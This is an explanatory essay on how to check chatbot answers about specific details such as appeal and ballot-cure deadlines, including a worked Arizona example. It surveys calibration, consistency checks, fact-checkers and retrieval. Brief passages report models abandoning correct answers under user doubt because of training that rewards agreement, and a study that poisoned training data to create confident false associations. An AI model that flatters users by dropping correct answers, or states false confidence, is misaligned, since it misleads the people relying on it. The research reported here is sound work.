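Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 in the same request as the question takes much less compute than questioning it again. How well this works depends heavily on the model and the type of question.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. On multiple-choice medical questions, the models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points on average. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options, the difference was 49 to 84 points. A question about a local deadline is more like a SimpleQA question.

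Asking the model for three candidate answers in a single response, each with a probability, reduced its overconfidence. To measure this, Wu and colleagues gave a right answer with confidence $s$ a score of $s$, a wrong one $s + \ln(1-s)$, and an abstention zero. A wrong answer therefore loses about 0.3 points at 60% confidence and 3.6 points at 99%. Llama-3.3-70B's average score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, which is still worse than the zero it would have earned by never answering.

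They also tried correcting the confidence figures afterwards, using a set of questions with known answers. This cut the difference between confidence and accuracy to between 1.5 and 6 points in the five models they tested. But the models' average scores were almost exactly zero, about what they would have earned by always abstaining. The corrected figures roughly reflected how often the models were wrong overall, but did little to identify which answers to trust.

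Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than guessing this way. Fifty of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and models tended to state 25% for these. That is encouraging, but having four options makes 25% an obvious figure to state, and an open question about a deadline offers no such hint.

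Two studies from September 2026 found that overconfidence persists. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers that models gave with a stated confidence of 90 or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in these answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, except when the evidence it needed was buried. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 8 to 16 points on medical questions, though its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.80 on one of the medical tests.

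For some models, stated confidence is nearly useless. On questions about the contents of tables, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) gave five models the same table in several formats and checked whether their answers agreed, which reduced calibration error by 45% to 63%. But when Ding compared the two signals on 50 difficult science questions, agreement correlated only slightly more strongly with correctness than stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), and the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

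### Check questions that hide the draft

Chain-of-verification has a model check its draft by answering separate questions about it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) gives an example in which a model includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York. The model then writes a question for each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" When it answers each question on its own, it correctly gives Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, and it leaves both out of the final list.

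The check works best if the model answers the check questions without the draft in its context, because it tends to repeat invented details that are there. On list questions like this one, an ordinary answer from Llama 65B contained 2.95 wrong names on average. That fell to 0.98 when the model wrote the check questions and answers in one pass with the draft in context, and to 0.68 when it answered them without the draft. The average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 in the ordinary answer to 0.38 without the draft.

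An answer with six details would need nine requests instead of one: a draft, a list of check questions, six separate answers and a revision. One version also compares each check answer with the draft in a separate request, which brings the total to 15. These results come from a 2023 model that still got most names wrong after checking, so they are weak evidence of how much a current chatbot would gain. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead trains a model to carry out similar steps itself, including a check answer that doesn't depend on the first one.

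The check worked in the New York example because the model had learned where Clinton was born but hadn't used that knowledge when writing the list. A model that never learned the housing office's limit can only answer the check question with another guess. If the draft gives 30 days and the guess is 60, the conflict is a useful warning, but replacing 30 with 60 doesn't improve the draft.

### Errors that come back every time

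These methods mostly depend on variation, so they have trouble with an error that doesn't vary. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the start. They use "confabulation" for an answer that is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that it can change with something as irrelevant as the random draw. (This is nearly the opposite of how Kim and colleagues use the word.)

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. One model always named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a mistake that many websites also make. The right answer is magnesium. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 for errors that didn't. It can do worse than chance (an AUC of 0.5) because a repeated error has an entropy of about zero, while some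 correct answers vary a little and so look less reliable.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the question was repeated, but about as many that stayed the same. If that pattern continues, repeating the question will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

The rules that caused the clearest errors in the election tests are likely to produce this kind of mistake. A model that learned Minnesota's old witness requirement from years of official pages will probably state it every time. Repeating the question could expose the error only if the training text also contained enough about the new rule to make the answers vary.

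A model that has learned a false association can repeat it just as consistently. Cheang and colleagues generated five answers per question and found that a consistency check detected errors weakly connected to the person's name with an AUC of 0.84, but errors that depended on the name with an AUC of only 0.62. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) deliberately produced such errors by tying certain family names to certain attributes in the training data. As the link grew stronger, models made confident false statements based on it, and existing detection methods failed to identify them. Ellinger and Groh use agreement among 20 answers to decide how precise a model should be, but they warn that agreement shows what a model repeatedly produces, whether or not it is true.

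A chatbot can also invent the same deadline each time it is asked. If post-training has given it a fixed default appeal period, like the favourite random numbers Ansari found, the entropy will be 0 even though the model has no information about the office.

Newer models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question again. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 attempts in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check with ten attempts per question, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

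These rates can't be applied to deadlines because the questions were very hard, a few seemed to have the wrong answer marked as correct, and models partly favoured options because of their position in the list. The comparison between models is more useful, because it shows that agreement can be a fairly good sign for one model and a poor one for another from the same company. Errors on easier questions are rarer but just as stable. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used the American law school admission test, GPT-5 got about 97% of the official test right, and the few errors the leading models made recurred in all five attempts.

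### Asking a second model

A second model may not have learned the same mistake. Tan and colleagues checked how often other models repeated Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors. A larger Qwen model shared up to 28.7% of them on science questions, while Llama3.1-70B shared 15.9% on science and 5.4% on trivia. A model from another developer therefore seems to be the better choice for a second opinion. (Adding a probe on a second model's activations also improved detection of these errors.)

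Ding found much more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 14 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option in 10 of them, when chance would predict about five. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could still be a coincidence. The two studies measured different things, since Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong and offered only four options. The numbers are also small, but they are enough to rule out treating two chatbots' answers as independent.

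Models can share an error because they learned from the same web pages. If an agency changed its rule last year and hundreds of sites still carry the old one, two models may both have learned the old rule, or both may find the same outdated page when they search. In ISD's election test, five of six models gave an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature in Arizona, so a voter who compared two of them would probably have gotten an outdated deadline from both.

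Two models can also agree by guessing alike. If each gives 30, 60, 90 and 14 days in the proportions of the earlier example, they will give the same answer 30% of the time, even though neither has learned anything about the office. Agreement on an unusual figure, such as 21 days, is better evidence than agreement on 30, because two models are less likely to both guess it.

### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

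Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation gives the model no new information about the rule. The first answer stays in the context, which makes a repeat more likely, but the question also suggests that the answer was wrong, because in many conversations a question like this comes just before a correction. Training that rewards agreeing with the user would also make the model more likely to change its answer, and Gao and colleagues found neurons that, when amplified, made models more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. A changed answer may therefore be a response to the user's doubt rather than a sign that the first answer was invented.

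Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, notes that models are largely ineffective at correcting themselves without outside feedback. On a set of maths problems, the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected its errors at 1.6 times the rate of a stronger model. A more accurate model also has more correct answers that questioning can spoil. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 80 of 100 deadlines right, and questioning it again makes it abandon 10% of the correct ones and fix 20% of the wrong ones. It loses eight correct deadlines and gains four, leaving 76. At that starting accuracy, questioning helps only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils correct ones.

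### What a user can do

Repeating the question works better in a new conversation, where the first answer isn't in the context. The question should ask only for the detail, without including the number from the first answer. For example, "How many days do I have to appeal a decision by this housing office?" works better than "Is it 30 days?" A separate question should ask which event starts the appeal period.

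Asking three times is often enough to expose an unstable guess. With the proportions in the earlier example, all three answers would match only 10% of the time. If the model gave "30 days" a probability of 90%, all three would match about 73% of the time, so a user would usually miss the invention.

If the answers differ, the user should look up the deadline rather than rely on the most common answer, which in the example was 30 days, nine days longer than the real limit. If the answers all match, the deadline could still come from an outdated rule or be a guess that the model repeats, so anyone who could lose an appeal by missing it should still check the decision letter.

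## Checking a detail against sources

The decision letter can settle the question because the housing office wrote it independently of the model. People without such a letter have to find the rule themselves in a statute, a policy page or a form. A careless search can seem to confirm a false rule by turning up a real document that contains the chatbot's number, as a search of Air Canada's site for "90 days" could have done for Jake Moffatt.

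### The steps of a check

A check that can tell invented details from outdated and misapplied ones has six steps:

1. Isolate the atomic claim. "You must appeal in writing within 30 days under section 14(b)" contains three: the appeal must be in writing, the limit is 30 days, and section 14(b) sets it.
2. Add the place, the date and the type of person. "The limit is 30 days" becomes "A tenant who gets a decision from this county's housing office in December 2026 has 30 days to appeal." Without these additions, another county's rule could seem to confirm the claim.
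3. Find the controlling text, the one that would decide a dispute. For a public deadline this is usually a statute, a regulation or a court order, and for a refund it is the company's terms. News stories and help pages are useful mainly for locating it.
4. Compare the number, the unit, the event that starts the period and the exceptions.
5. Check that the text is in force on the date in question. Later amendments, temporary provisions and court rulings can all override it.
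6. Return a verdict of supported, contradicted or not found.

A claim is supported only if every part of it matches the source. If the office allows 30 days from the date on the letter and the chatbot counted 30 days from the day the letter arrived, the verdict is "contradicted", even though the number of days is right.

When a source contradicts a chatbot's answer, looking for the chatbot's version elsewhere can help explain the error. If the detail appears in an earlier edition of the rule, it is outdated. If it appears in another county's rule, the chatbot probably misapplied it. If it appears nowhere, invention is the most likely explanation.

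### Why "not found" does not prove invention

A search may fail to find a rule because the rule doesn't exist or because the searcher missed it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 local deadlines, of which 80 are real and 20 are invented. A search that finds 90% of the real deadlines misses 8, so 20 of the 28 deadlines it doesn't find (71%) are invented. If the search finds only half of the real deadlines, it misses 40, and only 20 of the 60 it doesn't find (a third) are invented.

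Small offices are probably closer to the second case, because their rules may exist only in a scanned PDF, in meeting minutes or on a form handed out at the counter. A model is also least likely to have learned these rules, so its answers about them need the most checking, even though they are the hardest to check.

Failing to find a rule is stronger evidence against it when the searcher has the text that should contain it. If the county's appeals ordinance ends at section 12, section 14(b) doesn't exist and the verdict is "contradicted". A company can also confirm that it has no such policy, as Cursor did. Otherwise, it is sensible to treat the detail as unverified and ask the office.

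### Arizona's five days

Arizona's counties compare the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with the one in the voter's registration record. If the two don't match, the county contacts the voter, who can "cure" the ballot by confirming the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked models about this, all except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a deadline of five business days after Election Day. With the place, date and person added, the claim is that an Arizona voter with a mismatched signature has until Tuesday, November 10, 2026, five business days after the November 3 election, to cure the ballot.

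The natural place to check this is the state's code, its permanent collection of laws arranged by subject. There, the Arizona Legislature's *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system* requires counties to accept corrections until "the fifth business day" after an election that includes a federal office. The midterms include federal offices, so the number, the unit and the starting event all match, and someone who stopped here would mark the detail "supported".

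That verdict would be wrong because of a temporary law outside the code. Section 22 of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2785* (2024) set the deadline at "the fifth calendar day after the election" for federal elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It begins with "Notwithstanding section 16-550", so it overrides the code. An official summary, the Arizona Legislature's *HB 2785* (2024), labels the provision "session law". Session law is binding, but the legislature doesn't have to write it into the code, and section 16-550 doesn't mention this provision. Even a reader who opens the right act might come away with the wrong deadline, because section 6 of the act amended section 16-550 but kept the five business days, and it comes well before section 22.

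The remaining question is whether the temporary rule was still in force in November 2026. The Arizona Legislature amended it later in 2024, apparently through *SB1285* (2024), and passed another election law, *House Bill 2022* (2026), in February 2026. Under Section 9 of that law, the temporary rule, as amended, continues to apply to elections with a federal office in 2026. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26, to Cure* (2026) shows how officials applied the rule to the primary on Tuesday, July 21. The deadline fell five calendar days later, on a Sunday.

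For the November election, the same count ends on Sunday, November 8, which contradicts the models' deadline. A voter who relied on their deadline could be two days late. The deadline is outdated rather than invented, because Gigafact's *Are voters allowed to fix ballot signature discrepancies after Election Day* (2022) gave five business days, the rule at the time. That fact-check is still online, so a person or program looking for confirmation could easily trust it.

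The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2022*, a summary of the 2026 law by the chamber's research staff, adds another trap. It describes the law as setting a "ballot signature curing deadline" of seven calendar days for general elections with a federal office. But the section it refers to covers something else, namely how soon officials must check the provisional ballot of a voter who has moved. Section 9 of the law states that it doesn't change the time for curing signatures. Seven calendar days after a Tuesday is the next Tuesday, and so are five business days, which makes the mistaken summary appear to confirm the outdated rule:

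| Text a checker might find | Time allowed | Last day for the November 3 election | Verdict on November 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Legislature, section 16-550 of the code | Five business days | November 10 | Supported |
| Gigafact, 2022 fact-check | Five business days | November 10 | Supported |
| Arizona House of Representatives, summary of the 2026 law | Seven calendar days | November 10 | Supported |
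| Arizona Legislature, section 22 of the 2024 act | Five calendar days | November 8 | Contradicted |
| Arizona Secretary of State, notice for the July primary | Until the Sunday after the election | November 8 | Contradicted |

A checker that went by majority vote would accept the error, because three of the five texts appear to support it, including two from the state's own legislature. To settle the conflict, the checker has to determine which text overrides the others.

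To check this deadline, a checker needs the date of the election as well as the text of the rule. "Five business days" was right in 2022 but wrong for federal elections from February 2024 through 2026. The temporary rule covers elections only through 2026, so the five business days in the code will apply again from 2027 unless the legislature intervenes. Votebeat (2026), which covers election administration, reported in February, while the legislature was debating the bill, that this change would move the deadline from the Sunday after the election to the Tuesday.

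The exceptions also need checking. A voter who forgot to sign the envelope has until 7:00 p.m. on Election Day to fix it, and in elections without a federal office, the limit for a signature mismatch is three business days. A chatbot that gave the five-calendar-day limit to someone whose signature was missing would be misapplying a real rule, and that voter would lose the chance to fix the ballot on election night.

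### Checkers that do this automatically

Software can carry out most of these steps, and researchers first used it to grade models. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a generated biography into individual claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Human checkers following this method found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims and about 71% of those from Perplexity, which searched the web before answering. An automated version estimated such scores to within two percentage points.

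That figure describes the average, not the individual verdicts. Suppose 60 of the 100 claims a checker examines are true. If it passes 10 false claims and rejects 10 true ones, the overall score is still the correct 60%, but a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. These errors matter little for ranking models, but a tenant checking one deadline needs that verdict to be right.

Wikipedia wouldn't contain the housing office's appeal period. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, searches Google instead. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and drops those irrelevant to the question. It then runs up to five searches per claim and judges whether the results support it.

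SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the claims, plus any that both it and the raters got wrong. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human raters. But SAFE checks whether search results support a claim, and "five business days" could pass that check in Arizona.

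Later checkers work more like agents, choosing their own next step. In FIRE (Xie et al., 2024), the model judges after each step whether it has enough evidence for a verdict and writes another search query if it doesn't. This cut the cost of running the model by a factor of 7.6 on average and the cost of searching by 16.5, with similar accuracy. The savings come partly from skipping searches when the model is confident. That could be a mistake when a rule has changed, because a model that learned the old deadline thoroughly may be confident enough to approve it without searching.

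Obeso and colleagues used a web-searching process to label details for their probes, and its error rates are a useful guide to how accurate such checkers are. If 50 of 1,000 details were invented, a checker with the same error rates would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 150 correct ones. Newer models probably do better, but a person should still look at the evidence behind a warning before discarding the detail, because the warning may be a false alarm.

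Other checkers do an easier task, which is to judge whether a given text supports a given claim. One is HallOumi++, from the AI company Oumi, which sorts claims into categories such as supported, inferred and embellished. On 25 accurate answers that people checked by hand, it made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Even a perfect checker's result depends on the text it receives, so if that text is section 16-550, the checker will find that it supports five business days.

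Numbers and conditions make checking harder. On *QuanTemp*, a 2024 collection of numerical claims from fact-checking sites, the best system the researchers tried had an average $F_1$ score of 58 out of 100. Checking a deadline can also require arithmetic. To compare "by November 10" with "the fifth calendar day after the election", a checker has to know the election date and count five days from it.

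Splitting an answer into small claims can hide an error. "Arizona voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature" could become three claims: voters can fix a mismatched signature, they have five days, and the period starts after Election Day. All three are true for November 2026, but the original sentence is false because the five days are calendar days. A claim about a rule is only useful to check if it includes the unit, the starting event and the people the rule covers.

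### What retrieval adds

Retrieval gives the model sources before it answers, rather than using them to check the answer afterward. In the housing office example, a model without the rule gave most of its probability to 30, 60 and 90 days. If a search adds the sentence "Appeals must reach this office within 21 days" to the model's input, 21 becomes by far the most likely number, because models learn to reuse figures from nearby text.

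GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked over 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Many of the remaining failures were answers that covered only part of the question.

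The assistant responds to 88% of the questions within its scope, and the team taught it to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to these responses, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. The models in the CitizenQuery test, by contrast, almost never declined to answer.

Retrieval's contribution to the rise is harder to determine. The assistant drew on GOV.UK from the start, and the Government Digital Service credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better underlying models (the latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude). It also reports that GOV.UK Chat beats consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for those assistants. It doesn't publish how many of the inaccurate answers contained an invented detail rather than an incomplete one.

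Legal research tools search some of the best-maintained collections, and their vendors once advertised them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim with about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than 17% of their answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about a third, and GPT-4, without a legal database, in 43%. Retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising implied.

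In one error, Westlaw cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to excuse a late filing. Lexis+ AI made a different kind of mistake when it presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The case it relied on was real, and the database contained both that case and the later one that overruled it.

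These products have changed since 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal tools and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools, but its sources were of lower quality. The scores combine several criteria, so they can't be compared with the earlier hallucination rates, but they suggest that human researchers make errors too.

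### When the search goes wrong

The simplest failure is that the model doesn't search, as probably happened with the uncited answers in the ISD test. An operator can prevent this by requiring a search for every question about a rule, at some cost in speed. (GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer.)

A model that searches may still find outdated information. De la Fuente and colleagues counted 36 responses in which DeepSeek treated 2025 as the current election cycle, along with 15 mentions of 2024 election dates. A fifth of DeepSeek's English answers were outdated. Muse Spark gave August 4 as the date of Arizona's primary, which the legislature had moved to July 21. Old pages and PDFs left on official sites contribute to the problem, and the ISD team advises election offices to look for them.

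Preferring government sources doesn't seem to be enough to ensure accuracy. Government sources made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Gemini was also the only model to avoid the outdated Arizona deadline. Six models are too few to show that source type is irrelevant, but the result fits the Arizona case, where the most official page available has the wrong rule for 2026.

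An answer can also link to sources that don't support it. Oumi measured this for the New York Times, using the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. It ran the questions from SimpleQA as Google searches and collected each overview with the passages it linked to. It then used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++ to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim. Oumi ran 4,326 searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

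The accuracy of Google's overviews rose from 85% with Gemini 2 in late 2025 to 91% with Gemini 3 in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers couldn't fully verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 in 100 to about 40. With Gemini 3, the linked passages supported only 67% of individual claims.

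One possible explanation is that the newer model has more built-in knowledge and so relies less on the pages it links to. Oumi suggests instead that models trained to reason at length may hallucinate more. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody outside Google knows exactly what text the model received. It may have received parts of a page that it didn't link to, in which case some "unsupported" claims had support that the reader couldn't see.

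Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on Google's own corrected version. That addresses the errors, but the questions are still hard trivia rather than everyday queries. Oumi also sells tools for building checkers like the one it used. Still, neither of Google's objections explains why support fell as accuracy rose, since the questions were the same both times.

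An unsupported detail about a deadline could matter more than the main answer. An overview might take "30 days" from the linked page and add, without support, that the period starts when the letter arrives. The study would count that as a correct answer to "How long do I have to appeal?" Few readers would notice the addition, because people trust an answer more when it has a link but seldom open the link. Checking is even harder for Spanish speakers. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers about the midterms were in Spanish.

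Finally, the page a model finds may be AI-generated. For the Washington Post investigation *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site listed the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. The site's owner has since corrected it.

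A checker that searched the web for this claim would have found the site and might have returned "supported". ChatGPT had a source for the district, but the program that wrote the page may have invented it. Once a site publishes an invented detail, other chatbots can retrieve it, and each copy makes the detail look better established. This is another reason to look for the controlling text instead of counting pages that agree.

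Of all the guides, 48% named no congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. Out of 100 guides, about 41 had the right district, 11 the wrong one and 48 none. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest such errors, but only because they usually left the district out. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, turned the 48% into an "error rate", which treats an omission as a false answer. (A voter guide without the district isn't much use, but it doesn't send anyone to the wrong race.)

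Some errors had no obvious source. ChatGPT listed a 2026 US Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year, and Amazon's Alexa+ included Chuck Schumer's New York seat, which wasn't up for election. Google's AI Mode placed an address from Maryland's 4th district in the 5th and said Steny Hoyer faced a challenger there, although he had announced his retirement in January. Google said its systems automatically corroborate claims on election topics "against trusted data sources", but any check run on that answer missed both errors.

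### Supplying official data directly

A company can connect a model to a maintained collection of official rules instead of leaving it to search the open web. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (October 20, 2026) announced that ChatGPT had such a connection in the United States. The data come from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with state and local election officials to compile registration rules, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements, and monitors them for changes. ChatGPT's answers also link to official sources. Anthropic has a similar partnership for Claude.

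The connection uses an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Luis Lozada, who runs Democracy Works, explained in the States United Democracy Center's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that his organisation's data have the advantage of coming from the jurisdiction responsible for them rather than from "whatever it finds online". Wikipedia alone supplied more than 12% of the links in the answers that States United studied, and no election official is accountable for its contents.

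In principle, this leaves the hardest steps of the check to Democracy Works. Its staff have to notice that a temporary law overrides Arizona's code, record the deadline as five calendar days, and change the record when the law expires. The model only has to request the record for the right state, election and problem, but it could still give a voter who forgot to sign the deadline for a mismatched signature. If the record is wrong, every chatbot that uses it will give the same wrong date, so comparing two of them would not reveal the error.

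No one seems to have published a test comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without the data. The Washington Post noted that the partnerships "did not prevent significant errors", but that is weak evidence against them. According to Wilkins, the Post published its findings on October 24, four days after OpenAI's announcement, so it probably collected many of the guides before the connection was live. The Post also tested districts and candidates, while OpenAI says the data covers how, when and where to vote.

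Gardner's figures are more relevant because they include a one-in-ten error rate for ChatGPT's answers on voting logistics. But they come from an October sample and don't separate answers from before and after the 20th. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their data in June. Asking their 150 questions again through the public version of ChatGPT would be a fair test, and the Arizona deadline would be a good question to start with.

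Even if the data work well, they cover only elections. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that such partnerships focus on major national elections and do less for primaries, local contests and off-year votes. Extending the approach to benefits, fees and appeals would require someone to maintain the records for each office. The British government can do this for GOV.UK Chat because it already publishes and updates the guidance. A small county's housing office may have only a PDF, and it can help chatbots and their users most by dating that PDF, keeping it current and removing the old version.

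## Matching the precision of an answer to what the model knows

If a chatbot cannot find anything a county has published, it has only its training to draw on. It can guess and risk being wrong, decline to answer and discard whatever it has learned, or give a less precise answer that is still true, such as the year of an event instead of the day. Researchers have tested this last option mainly on birth dates, birthplaces and biographies, where it works fairly well, but deadlines are harder.

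### Questions with several right answers

Much of this work builds on a test that Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. In December 2023 they repeatedly asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The year was right, but a test that accepts only the full date would mark the answer "1958" wrong.

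The GRANOLA test (short for "granularity of labels") lists the correct answers to each question from most to least specific. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any entry. It also gets an informativeness score of $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$ for matching entry $i$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the score falls as answers become less specific. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37.

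Yona and colleagues also proposed decoding with response aggregation (DRAG) to produce coarser answers. It samples several answers to the same question, as semantic entropy does, but then uses a language model to find what they have in common. For Bils, the result should be "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the output is "IDK" ("I don't know").

When the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 answered normally, half of its answers were wrong. DRAG cut that to a little over a third, and so did telling the model to answer "IDK" when it wasn't certain. With DRAG, though, the model abstained less often (on 7% of questions, compared with 20% with the instruction) and gave more answers that were correct but coarse (20%, compared with 5%). The figures imply that DRAG also lowered the share of questions answered correctly in full detail, from about 45% with normal answering to about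 37%.

DRAG also kept accuracy fairly steady for obscure subjects, while accuracy at the finest level fell steeply. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that models have coarse knowledge of rare subjects, but they acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. That guess would be unsupported by the definition used here, even when it was right.

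### Coarsening one claim at a time

A long answer mixes claims that a model has learned well with others that it hasn't, so one level of detail won't suit all of it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, adjust each claim separately, a method they call selective abstraction:

1. The model writes an ordinary answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too.
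4. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies.
5. It combines the surviving claims into a new text.

Suppose a model writes that a person was born on July 24, 1897, and is 60% confident in the full date, 80% in the month and year, and 95% in the year. With a confidence threshold of 85%, the revised text would keep only the year, whereas deleting the claim would lose that too.

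To evaluate the result, Goren and colleagues measure risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims that a checking program can't support from Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possible subjects:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |\mathcal E_c|}{\log |\mathcal E|}$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of all things of the same type as the subject, and $\mathcal E_c$ is the subset for which the claim is true. The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, so replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the claim's information.

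Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. The area under the curve of risk against coverage (AURC) summarises this trade-off. A lower AURC means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 open-ended questions on other subjects. Selective abstraction reduced the AURC by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for the other questions, compared with deleting doubtful claims. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies, where the AURC (multiplied by 100) fell from 11.64 to 7.49. The advantage was only 7% to 8% over a simpler method in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim once, without a series of versions to choose from. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making doubtful claims less specific, rather than from having several versions of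 each.

The threshold doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a smaller test with ten biographies, 81% of the claims in gpt-oss-120b's answers were unsupported, and 64% still were with a threshold of 80. A model can state 80% confidence in claims that are usually wrong, so an operator has to set the threshold using questions with known answers. When Goren and colleagues did this with 30% of their prompts, the risk on the remaining prompts was close to the target. To do the same for local deadlines, an operator would first have to look up the correct deadlines for many offices.

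Coarser answers aren't always more useful. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, language models acting as judges preferred the coarser version 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2's answers, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the coarser version in only three. Often the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Making answers coarser can remove more correct detail when the model is more reliable.

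At high thresholds, the text can become almost empty. One user asked why a friend had stopped replying after an argument, and the revised answer suggested that the friend "may be experiencing an emotion". (At a higher threshold, this became "experiencing something".)

### Training a model to stop at the right level

Selective abstraction needs several extra steps for each answer. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to give a suitably coarse answer directly. They used questions about when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died. For each question, they sampled 20 answers from the model and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. They then rewrote sampled answers to give that value and trained the model on them. If no value met that threshold, the training answer was "I don't know".

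The value shared across samples didn't have to be correct, because the aim was to teach the model to give the answer it already produced consistently. Before training, Gemma 4 31B said David Lean died on April 20, 1991, but he died on April 16. All 20 samples agreed on the month, and after training the model answered "April 1991", which is correct.

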